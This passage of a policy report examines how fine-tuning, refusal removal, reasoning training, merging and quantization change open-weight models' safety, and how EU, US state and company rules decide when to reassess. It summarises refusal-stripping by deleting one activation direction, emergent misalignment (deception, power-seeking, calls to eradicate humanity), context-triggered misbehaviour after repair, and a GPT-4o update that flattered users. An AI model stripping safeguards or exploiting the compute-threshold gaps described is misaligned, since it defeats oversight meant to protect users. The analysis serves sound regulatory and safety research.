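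Individual models often differed widely from the averages. One Llama fine-tune lost 14 points on harmful requests and another gained 6. A Qwen model for writing code lost 13 points, while one trained on harmful data lost fewer than 3. A Qwen variant for calling software functions gained 18 points, but its score for answering harmless requests fell by 30, so it had become more cautious overall. The audit also looked at four variants each of an 8-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter model. Among the smaller model's variants, the average score on harmful requests rose by 1.4 points and the cyberattack score fell by 8.4. Among the larger model's variants, the average score on harmful requests fell by 2.3 points and the cyberattack score stayed level.

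These losses are far smaller than those in the toolkit's runs, probably in part because of how the audit measured them. Its benchmarks include attempts to trick the model, and the unmodified Llama chat model scored only 55.8 on harmful requests, so its score had less room to fall. One Llama variant whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost fewer than 2 points on this scale. In the toolkit's tests, removing refusals raised the same base model's compliance from 2% to at least 58%. The audit therefore probably understates how readily a variant answers a plain dangerous request. Its scores are also noisy, since the three AI judges that graded the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them.

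Both sets of results support Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Neither supports the stronger claim that it always does.

#### Models trained to reason

Many developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way were less safe, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to consider whether to help.

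VibeThinker-3B is a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-3B. In a test of 200 harmful requests with eight attempts at each, an AI judge rated 15.4% of its responses unsafe, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model. A second comparison used two released branches of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. On two benchmarks, the reasoning branch gave unsafe answers to 7.6% and 15.3% of harmful requests, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for the ordinary chat branch. The two branches had different training data, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

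Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing its weights. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The smallest increase, in the 8-billion-parameter model, fell just short of statistical significance. When the judge also counted harmful material in the visible reasoning, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 points and were significant at every size. Latif and colleagues say that more reasoning raises the unsafe rate in all cases. The rate did rise in every comparison, but one of the increases could be due to chance, and the OLMo comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The Qwen3 result also means that a host can change a model's safety with a setting, which comparing weights would not detect.

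The OLMo results are also relevant to developers' own updates. On one benchmark, the chat branch gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of requests after its first stage of chat training and to 9.8% in its final version. Training can also reduce unsafe answers. Latif and colleagues used a short course of safety training to lower VibeThinker's rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, and its score on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%.

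### When a model gains new abilities

There is much less evidence on whether modification adds capability. In the toolkit's experiments, brief fine-tuning hardly changed scores on hazardous knowledge, and some of the larger models lost a few points. The public variants in *Safety Direction Adapter* scored lower on general knowledge and reasoning, by about 9 points on average for the two small base models, 13 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 8 for the 27-billion-parameter one. A typical hobbyist's fine-tune therefore seems to narrow a model's abilities more than it strengthens them. However, specialised skills are what would worry an evaluator, and the audit did not measure most of those the makers were trying to add.

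Longer training with more resources can do much more. VibeThinker has only 3 billion weights, yet Latif and colleagues describe it as competitive with the best closed models on standard reasoning benchmarks. They did not test whether it had also become better at anything dangerous. "Fine-tune" can describe both VibeThinker and a model trained for an afternoon on customer-service chats, so an evaluator cannot infer new abilities from the word alone.

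Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training restored such knowledge. The developer's published tests of such a model may therefore understate what a variant can do, even if the person who made the variant added no new information. Evaluators can check this directly by training the model for the dangerous skill and measuring the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

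### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that could kill the user and calls to eradicate humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because the user has not asked for anything harmful.

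In one of the broadest tests so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and looked for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery and help with weapons. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no broad misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour in the other models came from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. They trained each combination only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

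Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong, so a single misalignment score would not distinguish between them. Domingues and colleagues cite an earlier observation that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations.

Studies disagree on how often the effect appears. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports high rates in three models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts from other fields, each asked eight times, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two replications that found much weaker effects. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight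 models, mainly at the largest sizes. Dickson found rates well under 1%, although these were about ten times the models' rates before training. Dickson's control model, trained on similar material with an educational purpose, also misbehaved significantly more than the base model.

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Domingues and colleagues point out that the rate depends on which questions researchers ask, which AI model judges the responses and where they set the threshold for a bad answer. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial characteristics of the dataset. Earlier researchers had reported that a little corrective training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

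The phenomenon is real, but nobody can yet predict its size from a description of the training data. Harmful or wrong answers in the data are a warning sign, but their absence is only weak reassurance. Domingues and colleagues cite cases in which researchers produced the phenomenon with examples that were each harmless on their own. They also cite models that pass standard tests after an attempted repair but then misbehave when a particular context triggers it.

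Someone who has a model's weights may be able to predict how narrow fine-tuning will affect its alignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before any narrow fine-tuning, and used those recordings to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that part of the vulnerability lies in the base model, and that a laboratory could in principle look for it before release.

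### Merges and quantized copies

A merge's effect on safeguards depends on which models are merged. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three base models. They merged each base with a harmless mathematics specialist and, separately, with a model without safeguards, using four methods at five strengths. They then tested every merged model on the same 400 harmful requests.

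| Base model | Compliance before merging | With the mathematics specialist | With the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | Down to as little as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | Down to as little as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% for either kind of merge | 51–65% for either kind of merge |

The apparent improvement from the mathematics specialist comes mostly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so the effect on the two well-guarded models was probably close to zero. Mistral's safeguards were already weak, and each merge weakened them further. The choice among the four methods hardly mattered, since their results differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The requests were fixed, and Ma and colleagues found that models that looked equally safe on them could differ sharply under deliberate attack.

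A merged model can also refuse less often than one of the models it was made from. This was true of the most compliant model that Sokhansanj tested.

A merge of two safe models can lose a safety function that one of them had. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merges of two safety specialists, one trained to refuse and the other to recognise harmful requests. In every merge, the merged model kept the refusals but lost most of the ability to recognise harm. The refusal training had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as the recognition training, and the larger change overwhelmed the smaller one.

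People can also merge a chat model with the raw model it was made from. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such merges for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Safety scores on toxic language fell towards the raw model's level, while scores on hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat, at 60–62% for Qwen. The paper argues that these merges add no new risk when the raw model is already public, because a mixture must be at least as safe as the raw model. The results fit that argument but don't prove it, since a mixture might keep the chat model's skill at following instructions but lose its refusals, which would make it more useful to a malicious user than either original model.

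The evidence on quantization is only indirect. Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between numerical precision and compliance among the 20 modified models, and the second most compliant was a 5-bit copy. But all 20 probably had weakened safeguards already, so the comparison can't show whether quantization weakens intact ones. Latif and colleagues ran their two larger Qwen3 models at 4 bits in both reasoning modes, so their results don't isolate the effect of precision either. *Safety Direction Adapter* cites earlier findings that pruning (deleting some of a model's weights) and other small changes to the weights can break safety training. Quantization also changes the weights slightly, by rounding them. It would be reasonable to assume that a quantized copy has no new dangerous abilities, but not that its refusals are unchanged.

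### What the kind of modification can predict

The kind of modification is most useful for predicting a model's behavior when someone has weakened the safeguards on purpose. The model refuses far less often, its knowledge stays the same, and it can do no more than the base model could without safeguards. A platform that has a measurement of the base model's ability without safeguards can treat such a variant as unguarded without testing its refusals. The direction of a merge's effect is also fairly predictable if the platform knows both parent models and how strong their safeguards are.

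In ordinary fine-tuning, the maker's stated purpose is a poor guide to how refusals will change. It did not predict that the coding model would lose 13 points and the function-calling model would gain 18, so someone has to measure refusals in the variant itself. Bad answers in the training data only partly predict broad misbehaviour, and its form and frequency vary too much for a rule. Whether a variant has new dangerous abilities depends on the subject, quality and amount of the training, and a label such as "fine-tune" or "merge" doesn't specify these.

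| Kind of modification | What usually changes | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate removal of safeguards | Refusals collapse; knowledge stays the same | Llama compliance from 0–39% to 58–100%; public variants average 80%, unmodified models 19% | Strong: controlled tests of 11 models and a survey of 20 public variants |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Refusals often weaken and sometimes strengthen; general ability tends to fall | Llama compliance up 24 to 86 points in controlled runs; public variants from 14 points less safe to 18 points safer | Strong that it can happen, weak on how often |
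| Training to reason | Reasoning improves; refusals weaken somewhat | About 4 to 6 points more unsafe answers | Moderate: few models, and training data differ |
| Narrow training on harmful or wrong answers | Misbehaviour on unrelated questions | From under 1% to about a third of answers | Strong that it exists; replications disagree on how common it is |
| Extensive training in a new skill | Abilities grow | Large on reasoning benchmarks; unmeasured for dangerous skills | Weak for dangerous skills |
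| Merge with an unguarded model | Refusals weaken | Compliance from 17–20% to as much as 54–61% on well-guarded base models | Moderate: one study, consistent across four methods |
| Merge with a harmless specialist | Little on a well-guarded base model; weaker refusals on a poorly guarded one | Near zero, or 3 to 17 points more compliance | Moderate to weak: one study, one specialist skill |
| Quantization | Probably no new abilities; effect on refusals uncertain | No before-and-after figure | Weak: indirect evidence only |

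## Triggers based on how much a model was changed

If the label "fine-tune" doesn't indicate how a variant will behave, a regulator can ask how large the change was. The person who made the change can usually work that out from training records, without testing the modified model. The European Union has adopted a rule of this kind, which measures the size of a change by the computing power used to make it.

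### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

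Some modifiers don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. For them the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed number of operations:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, because the Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵;
- about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models, because the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose above 10²³.

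Most models in each group exceed these levels, so a modifier who doesn't know the original figure usually faces a stricter threshold than one who does.

A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, all covering only the modification. Crossing the threshold requires a new safety evaluation only if the original model posed systemic risk, a category limited to the most advanced models. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

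The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life cycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that the threshold therefore never applies to the developer's own updates. A developer could double the computing power used to train a model, and it would still legally be the same model. Instead, the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess it continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. When someone else fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it is less clear who made the modification. The Commission suggests that this may depend on who controls the weights, which would often be the developer.

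The rule appears to have come through 2026 unchanged. In July the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on "nudifier" apps and several smaller changes, but nothing about people who modify general-purpose models. (Mayer Brown also gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, apparently by mistake.)

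### What the rule would flag

For large language models of the standard dense type, the Commission offers this approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. The factor of 6 comes from adding the roughly two operations per weight needed to run the model on one token to the roughly four needed to calculate how to adjust the weights.

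Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the modifier also trains every weight, P cancels out and only the amount of data matters, so the modifier would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A fine-tune on 50 million tokens, a generous amount for a specialist assistant, uses 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

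| Change to the 70-billion-weight model | New training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization or a simple merge | None | Almost none | Almost zero |
| Removing refusals with a few hundred examples | Under 1 million | Under 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | Under 1/5,000,000 |
| Fine-tune for a specialist assistant | 50 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1/100,000 |
| Long training on one technical field | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1/500 |
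| Retraining at the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

The 50-million-token fine-tune takes about 12 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, while reaching the threshold takes about 1.2 million chip-hours, or seven weeks on a thousand chips. These estimates follow the Commission's worked examples, in which the chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second and training is assumed to achieve half of that.

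Hardly any hobbyist or small company will do that, so the rule will almost never flag a harmless variant. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking". But the rule misses almost all cases of the best-documented danger, the removal of a model's refusals, because that takes so little training.

Lowering the threshold would not fix this. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the 2025 draft set the threshold for modifiers at about 3 × 10²¹ operations. For the 70-billion-weight model, that is 700 times lower than the final rule's threshold, and it would cover the long technical training in the table. The 50-million-token fine-tune would still fall short by a factor of more than 100. A threshold low enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover almost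 every other fine-tune.

Compute is a better guide to new abilities, since long training on a great deal of data is the main way to add them, but the rules for counting it have gaps. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, often stronger, model. The Commission's rules leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so a modifier can pass on skills that took a lot of compute to develop while reporting little. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also leave open whether successive modifications add up. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total. If regulators looked at each step separately, three successive modifiers could each add 30% to the compute behind the version they started from. The total would more than double (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), and none of them would become a provider.

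### The Commission's case for a high threshold

The European Commission defends the high threshold mainly by arguing that it gives developers certainty and keeps their burden light. It wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. A modifier can estimate compute before starting work, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. The Commission can't list in advance every ability that would make a model general-purpose. It calls compute an imperfect proxy, but it has found no better measure that small companies could easily apply and promises to keep looking. It made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike, since training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

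This is a good argument for a rule about who must file documents. If every fine-tune created a provider, regulators would receive large amounts of paperwork about harmless models. But the rule provides less certainty than the Commission suggests. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) are compliance professionals who advise or run companies that build on other firms' models. Their paper, *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, points out that modifiers often lack the information they would need from the original developer to estimate whether they have crossed the threshold. It also reports that the AI Office acknowledged during the consultation that the threshold may miss changes that use little compute but substantially alter a model's risk.

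The one-third figure is also only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, and stripping the safeguards from a very capable model could arguably meet that test however little compute it took. The Commission could therefore still treat such a modifier as a provider, but it would have to find the variant some other way, because the modifier would have no compute figure above the threshold to report. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

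### Who answers for smaller changes

Neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, which had no part in the change, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name or trademark. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick recommends contracts that require modifiers to report changes, allow audits, limit what they may modify and cover any resulting fines.

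Such a contract can work between two companies, but it works badly for open-weight models, because a model whose licence restricts modification loses the Act's exemptions for free and open-source models. The Commission allows proportionate, safety-related limits on use, but these don't require anyone to report a change. In practice, for most variants of open-weight models, nobody has a duty to notice that a small change has weakened the safeguards.

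### "Substantially modified" in US state law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets no numerical threshold for how much a model must change, whereas the EU does. The law covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law as signed doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

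This approach covers developers' own updates, which the one-third rule exempts, and a company's criterion can include changes that use little compute but affect safety. The weakness is that the company picks the criterion. A developer under pressure to release can choose a lenient one, and two developers can treat the same update differently. Publishing the criteria at least lets outsiders compare them and object.

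The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different measure, covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. It would have covered some of the distilled models that the EU's rule misses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so the June text is a better guide to how a state could write such a rule than to what New York now requires.

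### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have a longer history with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-based medical device submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the planned changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and what results count as a pass. It also assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release a change that the plan covers and that passes the tests. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

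For planned updates, the FDA in practice approves the kind of change and the pass mark beforehand, and the maker tests each updated version once it exists. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the FDA as allowing these updates only if the maker can show in advance that they are safe.

EU law has a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider foresaw and covered in the first assessment doesn't count as one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) uses invented cases to show why the size of a change is a poor guide to whether a system needs a new assessment. An employer can alter a screening system's risks by lowering the shortlist cut-off in the settings menu, without touching the code or training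 data. In a hospital, a tool that scores patients' surgical risk is recalibrated by its maker under an approved plan and becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its score feeds into two other systems, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that monitors patients for deterioration after surgery. Those systems may now be working outside the range in which their makers validated them, though nobody has changed either one.

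Schnurr also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and so how much later change it will cover. A regulator would have to refuse plans so broad that they permit almost anything. General-purpose systems pose a further difficulty because they usually have no initial assessment tied to a specific purpose, and so no agreed baseline for judging changes.

A developer of a frontier model could still write a plan based on its own safety evaluation. The plan might permit monthly retraining on up to 50 million tokens of new conversations, with no changes to the filters, provided that the rate of unsafe answers on a fixed test is no more than one percentage point above that of the evaluated version. Any other change would require a full evaluation. OLMo 3, whose rate of unsafe answers rose by about 5 points after the first stage of chat training, would have failed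 that test however little compute the later stages used. The token limit keeps changes within the range that the evaluators considered, and the test detects increases in unsafe answers that can occur even within that limit.

Approving a training procedure also requires evidence of how often it fails. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained nine language models at four data sizes to detect made-up answers, and repeated each of the 36 set-ups 59 times with different random seeds. In one set-up, most runs scored about 0.97 out of 1, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. The average score did not reveal these failures. Choi and colleagues also found no failure rates reported in 300 model cards for fine-tuned models on Hugging Face.

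They propose that whoever does the training publish the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure probability, so that a regulator can set an acceptance criterion. With no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound is the value of ε that solves (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05. This bound is just under 5% for 59 runs, but 95% for a single successful run, which is too high to give any assurance. Repeating the 12-hour fine-tune 59 times would take about 700 chip-hours, which a company that retrains a model for hundreds of customers could afford. The experiment measured performance on a narrow task, so we don't yet know whether refusals fail as erratically from one run to the next.

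Change plans suit developers and companies that a regulator can identify. Someone who uploads a variant anonymously has no plan to follow, so a platform has to judge that variant by the file itself.

### Measuring the change in the weights

A platform that holds both the parent's weights and the variant's can measure the change by subtracting one set from the other. The usual measure is the relative distance, ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖, where W is a matrix of the parent's weights, W′ is the corresponding matrix in the variant, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The calculation needs no information from the uploader and takes far less computing than a safety test. A distance of zero shows that the weights are an exact copy, so the parent's evaluation still applies.

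The distance can also rank variants in the wrong order. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that deleting a single direction from a chat model's internal activity can remove its refusals, which amounts to a small edit of the weight matrices. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, deleting one typical direction out of 4,096 gives a relative distance of about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%. Rounding the same matrix to 4 bits shifts a typical weight by very roughly a tenth of its size, for a relative distance near 10%. A trigger set at 5% would flag the 4-bit copy and pass the model without refusals. Reordering a layer's internal units, with matching changes in the next layer, can also produce a large distance with identical behaviour.

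A useful measure would count a change in the weights only to the extent that it affects behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues come closest. They choose a score for the behaviour they want to preserve and a limit on that score, such as an error rate of 5%. They then search for a range around each weight such that, if every weight stays within its range, the average score on a set of test examples can't exceed the limit. They prove this by calculating the highest and lowest possible values at each layer in turn, which gives a worst case that covers every combination of weights in the ranges. Anyone can then train the model by any method on any data and then return any stray weights to the nearest edge of their ranges. If a weight's range is 0.4 to 0.7 and training pushes it to 0.9, it goes back to 0.7.

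To account for the limited number of test examples, the guarantee requires subtracting a margin from the limit. For a score between 0 and 1, N examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2N). With 1,000 examples it is 3.9 percentage points, so to certify an error rate below 5%, the worst-case error rate on the test set would have to be about 1.1% or lower.

This would give regulators a defensible trigger based on distance. A platform would compare each of a variant's weights with that weight's two bounds, exempt the variant from retesting for that behaviour if every weight stayed within them, and test it otherwise. A variant outside the bounds could still be safe, but the proof wouldn't cover it. The certificate would hold only for requests like those in the test set, so it wouldn't protect against a new kind of jailbreak.

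So far the method works on small problems. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on a small network that reads handwritten digits, on the last layer of an image classifier, and on single layers that sort text into categories using the fixed output of larger language models. In these tests, it gave useful guarantees while preserving much of the original accuracy. But the worst-case bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, until they allow almost no change to the early layers. They argue that the method applies in principle to models of any size, but they didn't certify the refusals of a chat model, which is the guarantee that a hosting platform would need most.

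## Triggers based on comparison with a model already assessed

A regulator can also ask whether a variant is more dangerous than a reference model that has already been assessed and found acceptable. If the variant is no more capable than the reference and has equally strong safeguards, much of the earlier evaluation still applies. Comparison can catch changes that need little computing power, which the EU's one-third rule misses, and it covers developers' own updates. The result depends heavily on which model is the reference and who chooses it.

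### What reopens an assessment under the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice* must describe and justify their trigger points for lighter tests in a safety framework that they send to the AI Office. Measure 1.2 suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or affordances, such as the tools a model can use. For example, a company might test every month and again before giving the model a new tool. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation.

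The company also monitors the model after release and collects reports of serious incidents. Depending on what it learns from the tests, monitoring and reports, it broadens or deepens its assessment, or repeats the full process of identifying the risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing any that are not. It can reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. For example, a company that gives its model the ability to run code might repeat the cyberattack tests but keep its earlier results on persuasion.

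Measure 7.6 covers events that undermine the original decision. Before release, each company sends the AI Office a report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the justification no longer holds. The Code gives these examples:

- one of the listed conditions has come about;
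- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute;
- people are using the model in materially different ways or have built it into different systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new findings cast doubt on the original tests, or test methods have improved materially.

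Most of these triggers can occur without any change to the weights, for example when a model is given more inference compute. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 attempts and 99.4% for 100. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer therefore gains a lot from more attempts.

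The clause about similar models could also apply to variants made by other people. If someone's fine-tune of an open-weight model contributes to a serious incident, and the fine-tune still closely resembles the original model, the original developer may have to reopen its own assessment.

When a company deliberately changes a model and the change calls for an updated report, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe for every identified risk. The six-month rule is useful because the regulator still learns of a series of updates that are each too small to count as material.

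The Code doesn't define "materially", so the company makes the first judgement, as it does under California's SB 53. But under the Code, the AI Office receives the company's full reasoning and can challenge it, while the public sees at most a summary.

### Which versions to assess

A developer may have dozens of versions of one model in use. Under the Code, an assessment covers all the versions that together account for the model's systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A company with 30 fine-tunes of one model might test the strongest one, a copy of it without safeguards, and the chat version with the most users.

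A hosting platform could use the same rule to choose among models derived from a popular base model. It would need to judge "most advanced" separately for each risk, since a model fine-tuned for laboratory biology may be worse than the others at everything else. The Code likewise requires that outside evaluators get access to the version most capable with regard to the risk in question.

### When a model counts as similarly safe

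Under Appendix 2 of the Code, the company compares one model version with one other, separately for each systemic risk. A model can therefore pass the comparison for cyberattack risk and still need a full assessment for biological risk.

The company first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full process, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office.
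2. The company knows enough about the model's architecture, abilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it also meets three conditions:

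1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company can disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

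If information is missing or the measurements are uncertain, the company must leave a wide enough safety margin. It must also justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

In return, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access after release. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has few specific duties left for those two. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a separate section for such comparisons in its template for company frameworks.

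This seems a sensible way to avoid repeating evaluations for weaker models in the same family as a well-tested one. For fine-tunes, much depends on the third condition. Dombrowski and colleagues found that stripping a model of its safeguards hardly changes its knowledge, so a stripped model could pass the benchmark comparison. But a company that removed the safeguards itself would know about that difference and could not call the model similarly safe.

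A company that weakened the safeguards by accident might not know it had done so. The benchmarks in Appendix 2 measure ability, and the appendix doesn't expressly require a test of refusals. The AI Office could argue that the published evidence on harmless fine-tuning is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it would be simpler to require a refusal test with every comparison.

A model released before 10 July 2025 can also meet the first condition for a "safe" reference model, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. This matters less over time because new frontier models will score well above anything released before that date, but developers of smaller models can still use these older models as references.

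A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks are not acceptable after all. The company then has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it, or to complete the assessment work it skipped. Six months is a long time for a widely used model. But the Code counts safe reference models as "similar" models, so a serious incident involving the reference can also reopen the dependent model's assessment under Measure 7.6. The deadline is then a "reasonable" time instead of six months. To identify the affected models, a company needs a record of each model it accepted by comparison and the reference it used.

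### Triggers in companies' own frameworks

The leading American developers first set their triggers as fixed multiples of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. They have since moved towards triggers based on judgements about ability or on a regular schedule.

| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | February 2026: a risk report every three to six months |
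| OpenAI | 2023: a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't address |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | September 2025: a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

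If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's early rule would have called for six rounds of tests, Anthropic's for three and Google DeepMind's for two. These differences suggest that the companies chose the compute multiples that trigger testing largely by judgement. The multiples also reflected little of the effect of fine-tuning, so two of the companies added a time limit.

The updates that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers include a significant change in how people can use a model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or publishing its weights, if the change makes the existing reports inapplicable. They also include incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Capability gains indicate danger more directly than a compute multiple does, but a company can notice an unexpected gain only if it already tests every update in some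 way.

The trigger also covers only the dangers the framework tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The GPT-4o update that flattered users came out in the same month and increased none of these, so it would not have set off the trigger.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models, released the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek approves online services and published weights separately, so a model it offers through its website doesn't automatically qualify for open release.

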